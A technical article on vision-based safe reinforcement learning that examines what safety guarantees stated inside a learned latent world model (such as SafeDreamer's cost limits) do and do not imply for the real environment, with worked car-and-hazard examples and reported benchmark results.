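# Safety guarantees relative to learned latent world models in vision-based safe reinforcement learning

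## Background: safe reinforcement learning from images with a learned model

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains agents to pursue a goal by trial and error while keeping harmful events rare or absent. The agent is a program that controls a real or simulated robot. At each time step, it takes an action and receives an observation and a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's behavior to maximize the total reward. In vision-based safe reinforcement learning, the observations are camera images.

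Many vision-based agents learn a world model: a set of neural networks that compress the images into a short vector of numbers and predict how that vector changes under a given action. With such a model an agent can simulate an action before taking it, and drop the action if the simulation ends badly. Whatever safety comes out of this holds first of all inside the model. Whether it also holds in the real environment is a separate matter. ("Real" means the environment the agent acts in, which in most experiments is itself a physics simulator.)

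### Reward, cost and a limit

In one Safety-Gymnasium task, a small car with an onboard camera must reach a marked goal on a flat floor while avoiding patches that are off limits. Safety-Gymnasium is a collection of simulated environments that Ji, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). According to its *Car* entry, the car has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. An action is therefore two numbers, one for each driven wheel, and driving straight requires both.

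The reward at each step is proportional to how much closer the car has come to the goal. The car gets a bonus for reaching the goal, which then moves to a new location. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* entry, the level 1 simulator places eight hazards at random, adds one vase that does not affect safety, and cuts the episode off after 1,000 steps.

The simulator represents safety with a cost, which it returns alongside the reward at every step. According to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, the car incurs a hazard cost only inside the hazard's radius, and this cost increases toward the center. Hazards are not solid, so the car can drive through one without a collision, and only the cost signal indicates that it did something unsafe.

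The usual mathematical frame for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process: states, actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. Adding a cost function and a limit $b$ turns it into a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements for learning agents. The task is to find a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

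$$\max_{\pi}\; J^R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^C(\pi)\le b,$$

$$J^R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J^C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, the expectation is over the randomness in the environment and the policy, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, gives later steps less weight.

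Ray and colleagues argue that if a penalty is subtracted from the reward whenever the car enters a hazard, nobody can tell from the size of the penalty how safe the resulting behavior will be until the algorithm has run. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe car, and one that is too large may keep the car from learning anything. A limit on cost specifies the safety requirement directly. Somebody still has to write a cost function that captures what counts as unsafe, and using constraints doesn't make that easier.

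Reward and cost conflict on the car task, even in the version without a camera. In tests by Ji and colleagues, PPO, which ignores cost, reached an average return of 32.57 at an average cost of 58.91. A variant that adjusts a penalty during training to limit cost reduced the average cost to 9.84, but the average return fell to 14.57.

Their limit of 25 applied to the average cost per episode, so a car that runs up a cost of 100 in every fourth episode and none in the others complies. Discounting weakens the requirement further. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost at step 500 counts for less than one percent of its original value. The framework also allows stricter constraints, and Ray and colleagues mention capping the probability that the total exceeds some amount and setting a separate constraint for each state. Experimenters tend to report simpler measures. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues,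 2023), for example, reports the average undiscounted cost of ten 1,000-step episodes and, separately, the average cost per step over the whole of training, when an agent that learns by acting in its environment has most of its accidents. "The agent satisfies the constraint" can therefore mean several different things, depending on the author.

### What one image leaves out

All of this assumes that the agent knows the state. The agent nearly does in the version of the task without a camera, because the observation includes 16 lidar-style readings for the hazards. A camera frame gives less information, since it doesn't show the car's speed or any hazards behind the car.

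*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) treats control from images as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A hidden state $s_t$ evolves according to the environment's dynamics, each image $o_t$ is drawn from a distribution $p(o_t\mid s_t)$, and the policy has to work from the history of images and actions. In one of the paper's test tasks, balancing a pole on a cart, the camera is fixed and the cart can move out of sight. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) describes the same problem in Atari games, where the agent sees the pixels but not the emulator's memory, so one observation can correspond to many underlying states.

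The car's camera can show the same frame whether there is a hazard just behind the rear wheel or only empty floor. Reversing is unsafe in the first case and safe in the second, so a rule that uses only the current frame cannot choose correctly in both. The agent therefore needs a running summary of what it has seen and done.

### The recurrent state space model

The best-known summary of this kind is the recurrent state space model (RSSM), which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues built for their 2018 agent, PlaNet. It later became the core of the Dreamer series of agents. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the third generation of Dreamer outperformed specialized methods on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. Newer designs exist, but *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) still calls the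 RSSM a dominant architecture for model-based learning from images, and much of the safety work builds on it.

The version in Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, has three moving parts:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t),\qquad z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t).$$

Suppose the car has just turned left.

1. A recurrent network $f$ updates the recurrent state $h_t$ from the previous latent state and the action, the turn. No image enters at this point. This is the model's memory, and the only place where a hazard that has slid out of view can leave a trace.
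2. From $h_t$ alone, the network $p$ predicts a distribution for the second component, $\hat z_t$. Together $f$ and $p$ make up the latent dynamics.
3. The new camera frame arrives. The encoder $q$ combines it with $h_t$ and produces $z_t$.

The pair $(h_t,z_t)$ is the latent state, the numbers the model uses to represent the car's current situation. Small networks called heads take it as input. Dreamer has one head that predicts the reward and one that predicts whether the episode continues, plus a decoder that reconstructs the camera image. Constrained variants such as SafeDreamer add a cost head, which predicts $\hat c_t$ from the same latent state.

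Hafner and colleagues found experimentally in 2018 that their agent needed both a deterministic and a random component in its model. A purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its inaccuracies, while a purely random model has trouble retaining information over many steps.

Training draws sequences of images, actions, rewards and costs from a buffer of past experience and adjusts all the networks together. Up to weights on the individual terms, the constrained version minimizes

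$$\mathbb{E}_q\sum_t\Big[-\ln p(o_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid h_t,z_t)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

The first three terms are small when the latent state suffices to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and the cost. The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the encoder's distribution, which is computed using the image, with the prediction made without it.

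DreamerV3 (2023) uses this divergence in two loss terms. The first, at full weight, trains the prediction to match the encoder's output. The second, at a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce latent states that are easier to predict. The second term could make the encoder discard information, since latent states with hardly any information are the easiest to predict, so Hafner and colleagues switch both terms off once the divergence falls below a fixed threshold.

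The divergence measures only one-step predictions, each starting from a latent state that an image has just corrected. As the PlaNet paper pointed out, real networks have limited capacity, so the one that best predicts single steps is generally not the one that best predicts long sequences. A model with perfect one-step predictions would also predict long sequences perfectly.

### Corrected and predicted latent states

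While the car is driving, a new image arrives at every step and the encoder uses it to update the latent state. The state before the update is the prior, and the state after it is the posterior. An imagined rollout starts from a posterior state and then uses only priors. At each step, the model applies an action and feeds its own prediction $\hat z_t$ back in as if it were an encoded observation. No new images correct these predictions, so an error at step 5 becomes part of the input for step 6.

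Such rollouts can look very good. In one demonstration, DreamerV3 received five frames from a maze and the upcoming actions, and its decoder rendered the next 45 frames without further images. Berger and colleagues call rollouts that continue without images "prior" rollouts, and those that restart each one-step prediction from a corrected latent state "posterior-informed" rollouts. Testing posterior-informed rollouts provides little evidence of how prior rollouts behave after 15 steps.

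The model error is the difference between the predicted latent state and the corrected one that the encoder produces after the real step. An agent can measure this error as it drives. But the encoder is also a learned network, so both states may omit a hazard even when they agree.

### Models that do not reconstruct the image

Once training is over, the decoder has no part in choosing actions. PlaNet's designers kept it because reconstruction gives the networks a rich training signal. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, does without it and predicts the next latent state directly. The argument for this in *Delta-JEPA* (2026) is that planning needs accurate predictions of where different actions lead, and photorealistic images are beside the point. In the form that *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses for robot planning, with an encoder $E$ and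 a predictor $P$, the training loss is essentially

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|P(E(o_t),a_t)-E(o_{t+1})\big\|^2+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(E).$$

The first term compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of the image that actually followed. If this were the only term, the encoder could map every image to the same vector, which would make prediction perfect but the encoding useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the approach to driving, calls this failure representation collapse. The regularizer $\mathcal{R}$ is meant to prevent it.

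Older systems needed a set of tricks for that. *LeWorldModel* (2026) needs only the two terms above, using a regularizer that pushes the latent states toward a Gaussian distribution. It has 15 million parameters and trains on a single GPU in a few hours. Speed is a large part of the appeal. A survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, another model of this family, takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable planner that generates pixels takes about 4 minutes. Sixteen seconds is still far too slow for a moving car, but LeWorldModel plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks.

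The loss above has no cost term, and the planner in *Flow Policies* only compares imagined latent states with the encoding of a goal. For the car, the designer would have to add a cost head or a classifier for unsafe states. As written, $E(o_t)$ also depends only on the current observation, so the latent state no longer represents a hazard that has just left the frame unless the designer feeds in earlier frames.

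*VJEPA* (2026) states that, given future actions, the future of everything relevant to the task should depend on the past only through the latent state. Joint-embedding training encourages this property but does not guarantee it without further assumptions. A low training loss does not guarantee it for an RSSM either.

### Planning and training inside the model

An agent can use a world model while it acts, as PlaNet does at every step. PlaNet samples a batch of random action sequences, runs an imagined rollout for each, adds up the predicted rewards, and keeps the best few sequences. It then samples new candidates around those, and after several rounds it executes the first action of the resulting plan. When the next image arrives, it starts the search from scratch. Evaluating thousands of sequences per step is feasible because the method doesn't need to generate images. A constrained planner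 also adds up the predicted costs and prefers sequences that stay under the limit. Shields and latent safety filters also operate while the agent acts, checking each proposed action against the model and overriding it if it looks unsafe.

Dreamer plans during training. It starts from latent states from past experience and rolls the model forward 16 steps, with a policy network (the actor) choosing the actions. A second network, the critic, estimates the return beyond that point, and the actor learns from the rollout and this estimate together. Once deployed, the actor chooses actions directly from the current latent state, without searching. Huang and colleagues call this background planning, and call searching at every step online planning. They built SafeDreamer in both forms because online planning is too slow for some real-time uses.

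Background planning in SafeDreamer uses 15-step rollouts, while episodes last 1,000 steps. A rollout ends before a hazard that the car would reach on step 40, so that hazard counts only if a cost critic has learned to predict it. Either way, the agent keeps the expected cost under the learned dynamics below the limit. Huang and colleagues write this constraint as $J^C_\phi(\pi)\le b$, where $\phi$ denotes the world model's parameters. The car's actual expected cost is $J^C(\pi)$, which the agent can estimate only from episodes it has already driven.

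## What a guarantee relative to a learned model asserts

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven ways to state that an agent is safe. Work on world models mostly uses three kinds of statement: a limit on the expected total cost, a limit on the probability of any violation, and a set of states that the agent never leaves.

### Three forms of safety statement

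Suppose two cars incur one unit of cost for every step inside a hazard. The first avoids hazards in 99 episodes out of 100, but in the remaining episode it gets stuck in a hazard for 900 steps. The second spends nine steps in a hazard in every episode. Both have an expected undiscounted cost of 9 per episode, so both comply with the limit of 25 that Ji and colleagues used. But the probability that an episode contains a violation is 1 percent for the first car and 100 percent for the second.

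A designer who cares about this difference can limit the probability directly. Let $F$ be the failure set, the states that count as unsafe, which here means every state with the car inside a hazard. The requirement is then that the car enters $F$ within $H$ steps with probability at most $\delta$. Wachi and colleagues give an inequality that connects this to expected cost:

$$\Pr(s_t\in F\text{ for some }t\le H)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of steps }t\le H\text{ with }s_t\in F\big].$$

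The inequality holds because an episode with a violation has at least one unsafe step. An agent that averages fewer than 0.01 unsafe steps per episode therefore commits a violation in at most 1 percent of episodes. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that limiting the average number of unsafe steps still isn't equivalent to limiting the probability of a violation. For the car that sometimes gets stuck, that probability is 1 percent, but the inequality gives an upper bound of 9, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

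Both of these forms register a violation only when it happens, but a car can be outside every hazard and already unable to stop in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) defines safety over all future time, so a state that inevitably leads to a violation is unsafe even if it satisfies every constraint now. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) illustrates this with a robot braking in front of a wall, and the same calculation applies to the car. If the car heads straight for a hazard at speed $v$ and can brake at rate $a$, it needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, which is 50 centimeters at 1 m/s with braking of 1 m/s². Ignoring steering, a car 40 centimeters from the hazard at that speed has a cost of zero but will still enter it.

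The remedy is to find a set $S$ of states, none of them in $F$, such that from every state in $S$ some action leads to a next state in $S$. Control theorists call such a set controlled invariant. If the car is subject to disturbances, such as a slippery patch of floor, the action has to keep it in $S$ under every disturbance the designer allows for. A car that starts in $S$ and always takes such an action never commits a violation. This guarantee doesn't cover a car that starts outside $S$.

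Each form has one version for the real environment and one for the model. In the table, $x_t=(h_t,z_t)$ is the latent state, $\hat c$ is the learned cost predictor, and $\hat F$ is the set of latent states that a classifier labels unsafe. The subscript $\phi$ means that the latent dynamics generate the sequence.

| Form | In the real environment | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t)\big]\le b$ | $\mathbb{E}_\phi\big[\sum_t\gamma^t \hat c(x_t)\big]\le b$ |
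| Probability of any violation | $\Pr(s_t\in F\text{ for some }t\le H)\le\delta$ | $\Pr_\phi(x_t\in\hat F\text{ for some }t\le H)\le\delta$ |
| A set never left | From every $s\in S$, some action leads back into $S$; $S\cap F=\emptyset$ | From every $x\in\hat S$, some action leads back into $\hat S$ under the latent dynamics; $\hat S\cap\hat F=\emptyset$ |

Nothing in the right-hand column refers to an actual hazard. Huang and colleagues' problem statement replaces only the dynamics with a learned model and keeps the true cost function and starting states. Their planner, however, adds up costs predicted by the learned cost head, so in practice the agent works with the version in the table. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) makes the substitution explicit in its problem statement, which treats the true states and dynamics as unknown, gives the planner only images, and measures safety with a learned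 score on latent states.

### What is easily mistaken for a guarantee

Huang and colleagues describe SafeDreamer's performance as nearly zero-cost, based on an average over ten test episodes. Measured cost has a big advantage over everything in the right-hand column because it comes from the environment itself, but ten episodes are a small sample. A car that commits a violation in a quarter of its episodes still has about a 6 percent chance of completing ten in a row without one. A tester needs about 3,000 consecutive episodes without a violation, all under the same conditions, to rule out a violation rate above one in a thousand episodes with 95 percent confidence.

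Safety during training is also easy to confuse with safety in deployment. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) calls its method, DROPJ, "completely safe during training". The agent drives a simulated racing car and should stay off the grass. The researchers first train a world model on recorded episodes. A person then drives inside this model for a few minutes, compares pairs of short clips from those drives, and marks clips that show something unsafe. The researchers fit a reward model to these judgments, and the finished agent plans with both models. The agent takes no action in the real environment until it is deployed, so it cannot commit a violation before then. An agent that learned the same task by trial and error in the real environment spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass.

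The claim is true of the agent's own learning, but it leaves out the recordings, for which the researchers drove 600 episodes in the real environment, or 800 for a harder track with potholes and other cars. They mostly drove carefully but sometimes drove unsafely on purpose, because the model also needs examples of failure. Kazantzidis and colleagues treat these episodes as stand-ins for past accidents or for controlled ones, such as a vehicle rolling gently into a foam barrier. This is a sensible way to get the data, but it still requires accidents to happen.

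The claim doesn't extend to deployment either. Kazantzidis and colleagues write that violations can still occur there if the reward model fails to capture the safety requirements. On the harder track, agents that gave less weight to the grass kept a safer distance from potholes and cars but drove on the grass more often. The planner maximizes predicted reward with no limit on cost, so DROPJ supports none of the three statements in the table, even about its own model.

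Mestres and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee that covers training. Their algorithm updates a policy repeatedly, using fresh episodes each time. If the initial policy meets the constraint, then with probability at least $1-K\bar\delta$ no policy in the first $K$ updates violates it by more than a margin $\bar c$. The margin combines the bias of the algorithm's estimates with a sampling error, which the user can shrink by running more episodes per update. The guarantee weakens as training goes on, because the bound on the probability of failure grows in proportion to the number of updates. It also applies only to expected values, so single episodes can still be unsafe. In the experiments, a humanoid robot and a drone learned in simulation and then ran on hardware without further training, and these experiments did not meet all of the theorem's assumptions.

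A correct proof about an inaccurate model is harder to spot. Suppose the brakes in the learned world model are twice as strong as the real ones, so that the modeled car stops from 1 m/s within 25 centimeters instead of 50. A program correctly computes the largest controlled invariant set in this model, and the set includes the state where the car is 30 centimeters from a hazard and moving toward it at 1 m/s. From that state, the real car enters the hazard even if it brakes as hard as it can. Rechecking the proof wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it is in the model that the proof assumes.

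### The five conditions

Written out in full, the argument from safety in the model to safety in the world has five premises.

1. *Encoder condition*: the latent state keeps everything that safety depends on.
2. *Dynamics condition*: the latent dynamics are accurate wherever the agent goes.
3. *Cost condition*: the cost predictor, or the failure classifier, labels states correctly.
4. *Solution condition*: the policy really does meet the constraint inside the model.
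5. *Deployment condition*: the data behind the model represent the situations the agent will meet.

If all five conditions hold exactly, a guarantee in the model also holds in the real environment. An imagined rollout starts from the encoding of a real situation, so the imagined and real sequences begin at the same latent state. The policy depends only on the latent state, so its action probabilities are the same in both. By the dynamics condition, the next latent state then has the same distribution in both, and by induction so does every later one. The cost condition gives the two sequences the same costs, so $J^C(\pi)=J^C_\phi(\pi)$, and the solution condition puts this value below $b$. The other two forms of the guarantee carry over in the same way. Real models satisfy these conditions approximately at best, so bounds on cost error in terms of model error, and the transfer theorems that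 use them, add a margin.

The encoder condition comes before the rest because if the encoder maps a safe and an unsafe situation to the same latent state, no cost predictor can label both correctly. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the example of a cooking robot whose world model learns only from color images. An ordinary camera doesn't measure heat, so the encoder can map a hot pan and a cold one to the same latent state. The robot may still be good at its task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in something the agent needs to know to choose a safe action.

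The dynamics condition fails if the model has not learned an obstacle. The planner in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) has no separate map of obstacles and relies on the latent dynamics to predict that the robot cannot move into them. If the dynamics miss an obstacle, the planner can return a path that goes through it and reaches the goal only in the model.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested current models for a property stricter than these two conditions. They call a world model faithful if the latent state determines the full physical state and if predicting in latent space gives the same result as taking the real step and encoding what follows. They trained three types of world model, including DreamerV3, on three simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. None of the models solved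 its task by modeling the dynamics faithfully, although some earned high rewards.

The agent TD-MPC2 normally combines latent dynamics with learned estimates of reward and value. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned with its latent dynamics alone, the reward of the image-based agents fell sharply on two of the three tasks, so the other networks had been making up for poor dynamics. A good return in the real environment is therefore weak evidence for the dynamics condition.

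Safety doesn't always require a faithful model, because many physical details don't affect it. Speed does affect it, and inaccurate velocity was one of the two recurring failures that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found in models trained from images. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so if a car moving at 1 m/s needs 50 centimeters to stop, a model that estimates its speed as 0.8 m/s will predict only 32.

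The cost condition has the simplest counterexample, a predictor that outputs zero for every state. It satisfies every limit whatever the policy does, because the predicted total cost and the predicted probability of a violation are both zero, and the entire latent space counts as a safe set. Training can easily produce such a predictor. If the recorded car never entered a hazard, predicting zero everywhere fits the data perfectly, and if it spent one step in a thousand inside hazards, the same predictor is right 99.9 percent of the time. This is another reason Kazantzidis and colleagues needed deliberately unsafe driving.

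An agent can also fail the solution condition by not finding a policy that meets the constraint in its own model. For example, when SafeDreamer's online planner finds too few action sequences whose predicted cost is within the limit, it ranks all the sequences it sampled by predicted cost and keeps the lowest-cost ones, which may still exceed the limit. Its check also scales the cost over a short planning horizon up to a full episode, so it misses hazards just beyond that horizon. The solution condition is the only one of the five that a designer can check without reference to the real environment.

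Designers check the encoder, the dynamics and the cost predictor on recorded data, and those checks extend to new situations only if the deployment condition holds. Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colors of their racetrack after training. The agent still drove competitively when only the road or only the grass had a new color. When both did, its performance dropped markedly, which no test on recordings of the original track would have shown. The researchers think the reward model had learned to associate gray with road and green with grass, and could no longer guide the planner once both cues were gone.

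A similar debate concerns far more capable AI systems. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", in which a verifier proves that a system meets a safety specification relative to a world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, since somebody now has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model doesn't have to be exact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature is below 50. If that bound is correct, whatever a verifier proves for all temperatures below 50 holds in reality. Similarly, a sound model of the car would allow for the weakest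 brakes it could have, so the proof about stopping distances would hold for the real car. Ammann also suggests a monitor that compares predictions with observations and switches to a more cautious policy when they diverge. She considers the approach best suited to domains that people already understand well scientifically. Brakes fit that description, but a latent state learned from images hardly does.

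## Constrained Dreamer agents: keeping predicted cost under a limit

SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3 with the constraint $J^C_\phi(\pi)\le b$, which limits cost inside the world model. Huang and colleagues prove nothing about the real cost $J^C(\pi)$ and measure it instead. The agent comes in three versions: an online planner, the same planner with a Lagrange multiplier, and a policy trained in the background.

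### Planning with a cost check

The online planner uses the constrained cross-entropy method, a search procedure that Wen and Topcu published in 2018. Each time a camera frame arrives, the planner does the following.

1. It draws 500 sequences of 15 actions from a Gaussian distribution.
2. It rolls each sequence out in the world model from the current latent state, estimates the reward, and adds up the predicted cost of the 15 steps.
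3. It scales that cost up to the length of an episode.
4. It keeps the sequences whose scaled cost is below $b$ and ranks them by predicted reward. If too few sequences qualify, it goes back to all 500 and ranks them by predicted cost, lowest first.
5. It refits the Gaussian to the sequences at the top of the ranking and starts again from step 1. After six rounds it draws one sequence from the final Gaussian and executes the first action.

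With a horizon of $H$ steps and an episode of $L$ steps, the scaled cost is

$$\hat C_{\text{episode}}=\frac{L}{H}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{k}\,\hat c_{t+k}.$$

The discount factor is 0.997, which makes little difference over 15 steps. If the model predicts a total cost of 0.3 for a 15-step sequence, this scales to $(0.3/15)\times 1{,}000=20$ over an episode of 1,000 steps. Huang and colleagues set $b=2$, so the planner rejects the sequence. A sequence passes only if its predicted cost is below 0.03. If each step in a hazard costs 1, that is about a 3 percent chance of a single such step. One certain step in a hazard scales to 67, which exceeds even the usual limit of 25. In practice, the limit on episode cost comes close to a ban on any predicted cost in the next 15 steps.

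This check covers only those 15 steps, so it leaves out the cost the car has already accumulated in the episode and any hazard from step 16 on. The scaling assumes that the rest of the episode will resemble the next 15 steps, which is a poor assumption for a car passing one hazard on a mostly empty floor. Huang and colleagues chose this scaling because the alternative was to rely on the cost critic, which also has errors.

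The rule for handling too few qualifying sequences matters most when the car is in danger. If the car is moving fast between several hazards, the lowest predicted cost among the 500 sequences might be 0.3. That sequence fails the check, but the planner still favors it because the others have higher predicted costs. This is reasonable, since the car has to do something. But it means the agent acts even when it has found no plan with a predicted cost within the limit, and it has no rule for stopping or handing over control.

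A plan can also go wrong when plenty of sequences qualify. The final Gaussian is centered on the average of the best sequences, and the planner doesn't check the sequence it draws at the end. If half of the best sequences pass a hazard on the left and half on the right, their average goes through it. Repeated refitting should normally settle on one side, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee this. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) make the more basic objection that constrained cross-entropy planning treats its estimates as exact. A sequence whose true expected cost is 1 qualifies if the cost head predicts 0.02.

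### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method replaces the hard limit with a price. It turns the constrained problem into

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;J^R_\phi(\pi)-\lambda\big(J^C_\phi(\pi)-b\big),$$

where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that the agent gives up to avoid one unit of cost. Training raises $\lambda$ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. The designer chooses the limit and leaves the size of the penalty to the algorithm.

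SafeDreamer's background version applies this to a policy network. The cost head and the cost critic together estimate the cost $\hat C$ of each 15-step imagined rollout, including what comes after its end. With $\Delta=\hat C-b$, the actor's loss includes the penalty

$$\lambda\Delta+\frac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2,\qquad\text{and then}\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\;\lambda+\mu\Delta).$$

The coefficient $\mu$ never decreases during training. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\mu=1$, a predicted cost of 3 against a limit of 2 raises $\lambda$ to 1.5, and a predicted cost of 1 on the next update lowers it back to 0.5. The deployed actor doesn't search, so the limit affects its actions only through what it learned in training.

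This update uses no measured costs. If the networks predict half the true cost for every rollout, the actor can settle at a predicted cost of 2 while incurring a true cost of 4. Measured costs affect the actor only indirectly. The agent stores them in its buffer and retrains the cost head and the critic on new experience, which changes the predictions in the next rollouts.

The planner with a multiplier ranks the sequences that pass the check by $J^R_\phi-\lambda J^C_\phi$ instead of by reward alone. Its cost estimate includes the cost critic, so a hazard beyond step 15 can lower a sequence's rank. A controller computes the multiplier $\lambda$ from the cost of real episodes, using the amount by which the last episode's cost exceeded the limit, the increase since the episode before, and a running total of past increases.

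This feedback can correct an error that affects all plans alike, even if the cause of the error is unknown. If the model predicts half the true cost for every plan, it still ranks the plans correctly by risk. When real episodes go over the limit, the multiplier rises, and the planner gives up more reward to reduce predicted cost.

The multiplier can't correct for a hazard that the model has missed, because the predicted cost of driving into that hazard is zero and remains zero when multiplied. Retraining on the recorded accident may train the cost head to predict the hazard, provided that the latent state represents it, but this happens only after the car has driven into it. The multiplier also doesn't affect the check or what happens when too few sequences pass.

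The multiplier also has a narrow range. In Huang and colleagues' settings, each unit of cost above the limit adds 0.1 to the multiplier, which has a ceiling of 0.1. An episode with a cost of 3 therefore raises the multiplier to its ceiling, and one with a cost of 300 raises it no further.

An older agent, Safe SLAC, provides some evidence on whether real feedback is necessary. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), Hogewind, Simão and colleagues trained a latent model that predicts the next image, the reward and the cost. Their agent uses the model only to turn past images and actions into a latent state, and never runs imagined rollouts. A safety critic learns from recorded experience to estimate the future cost of an action, and the policy's loss includes this estimate multiplied by $\lambda$.

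Earlier work without cameras set the multiplier from the critic's predictions. Hogewind and colleagues found that the critic was too biased for their agent to learn a safe policy this way, and the standard remedies didn't help, so they set the multiplier from the total cost of each real training episode instead. They attribute the bias to the agent's limited view, to learning from old data, and to critic updates that look only one step ahead. SafeDreamer's background version sets its multiplier from predictions and still reduces its real cost, possibly in part because its estimates run over many steps.

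### Measured cost

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer with image inputs on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks. One was the car's goal task, and the other four used Point, a simpler robot with one control for turning and one for moving forward. Point had to reach goals among hazards at two difficulty levels, push a box to a target, and press buttons while avoiding moving objects. Each agent trained five times per task, for two million steps.

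All the agents worked under a cost limit of 2, including the older ones, whose designers had used 25. Huang and colleagues avoided a limit of zero because a trained cost head outputs a small positive number even in a safe state, so a planner with that limit could reject every sequence. They also gave the robots both forward and rear views, which makes the tasks easier than they would be for a car that cannot see a hazard behind it.

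SafeDreamer's average cost was close to zero on these tasks. The background version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier Dreamer-based agent that plans pessimistically over several sampled world models, and its cost was 94.3 percent lower. Each robot starts in a safe spot and could avoid cost by staying there, so low cost means little by itself. But on two of the Point tasks, SafeDreamer also matched the reward of DreamerV3, which ignores cost.

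One baseline planned with the simulator itself instead of a learned model, so its dynamics were exact, but it still struggled to stay safe among the moving objects of the button task. Huang and colleagues attributed this to its short planning horizon and lack of a cost critic.

They also ran the background version in three other simulators. The MetaDrive agent received some numerical readings in addition to images.

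| Simulator | What counts as unsafe | SafeDreamer | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | Collision or leaving the road | Cost 2.2, arrived in 100% of episodes | PPO with a penalty in its reward: cost 14.1, arrived in 72% |
| Car-Racing | A skidding wheel | Cost 0.04, reward 763.1 | DreamerV3: cost 580.1, reward 775.1 |
| FormulaOne | Hitting barriers or fences | Cost 0.43, reward 25.3 | DreamerV3: cost 56.36, reward 32.2 |

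In Car-Racing, SafeDreamer avoided nearly all skidding while giving up less than 2 percent of the reward. The MetaDrive result is less reassuring. The car reached its destination in all ten test episodes, but it averaged 2.2 steps per episode in a collision or off the road, even though it was tested on the same road where it had trained.

Further experiments suggest that prediction quality matters a great deal. When Huang and colleagues removed the image reconstruction loss, the cost did not come down. A larger random component in the latent state reduced the cost further. Giving more weight to the rare unsafe steps when training the cost head also seemed to help, as expected if the head otherwise learns to predict zero nearly everywhere.

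These figures describe trained agents. SafeDreamer fills its first buffer by acting at random, and it has to run into some hazards to learn about them. Huang and colleagues write that their agents behaved safely from early in training, but that training from scratch incurs substantial costs on every new task. The cost during training can be estimated from tests by Latyshev and colleagues, who trained SafeDreamer on lidar-style readings instead of images. On the car's goal task, its final cost was zero, but its average over all of training was 0.0127 per step, which adds up to about 63,500 units of cost over five million steps.

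Their final results were also less uniform. SafeDreamer reached a return of only 6.6 on the car task, against 34.8 for an agent that ignored safety. On the easier of the two Point goal tasks, its final cost averaged 10.3, with a spread of 9.5. These tests give no direct evidence about images, but they suggest that near-zero cost depends on the setup. Huang's *Model Card for SafeDreamer* offers more than 80 trained agents for download, so anybody could test them on the original tasks for thousands of episodes instead of ten.

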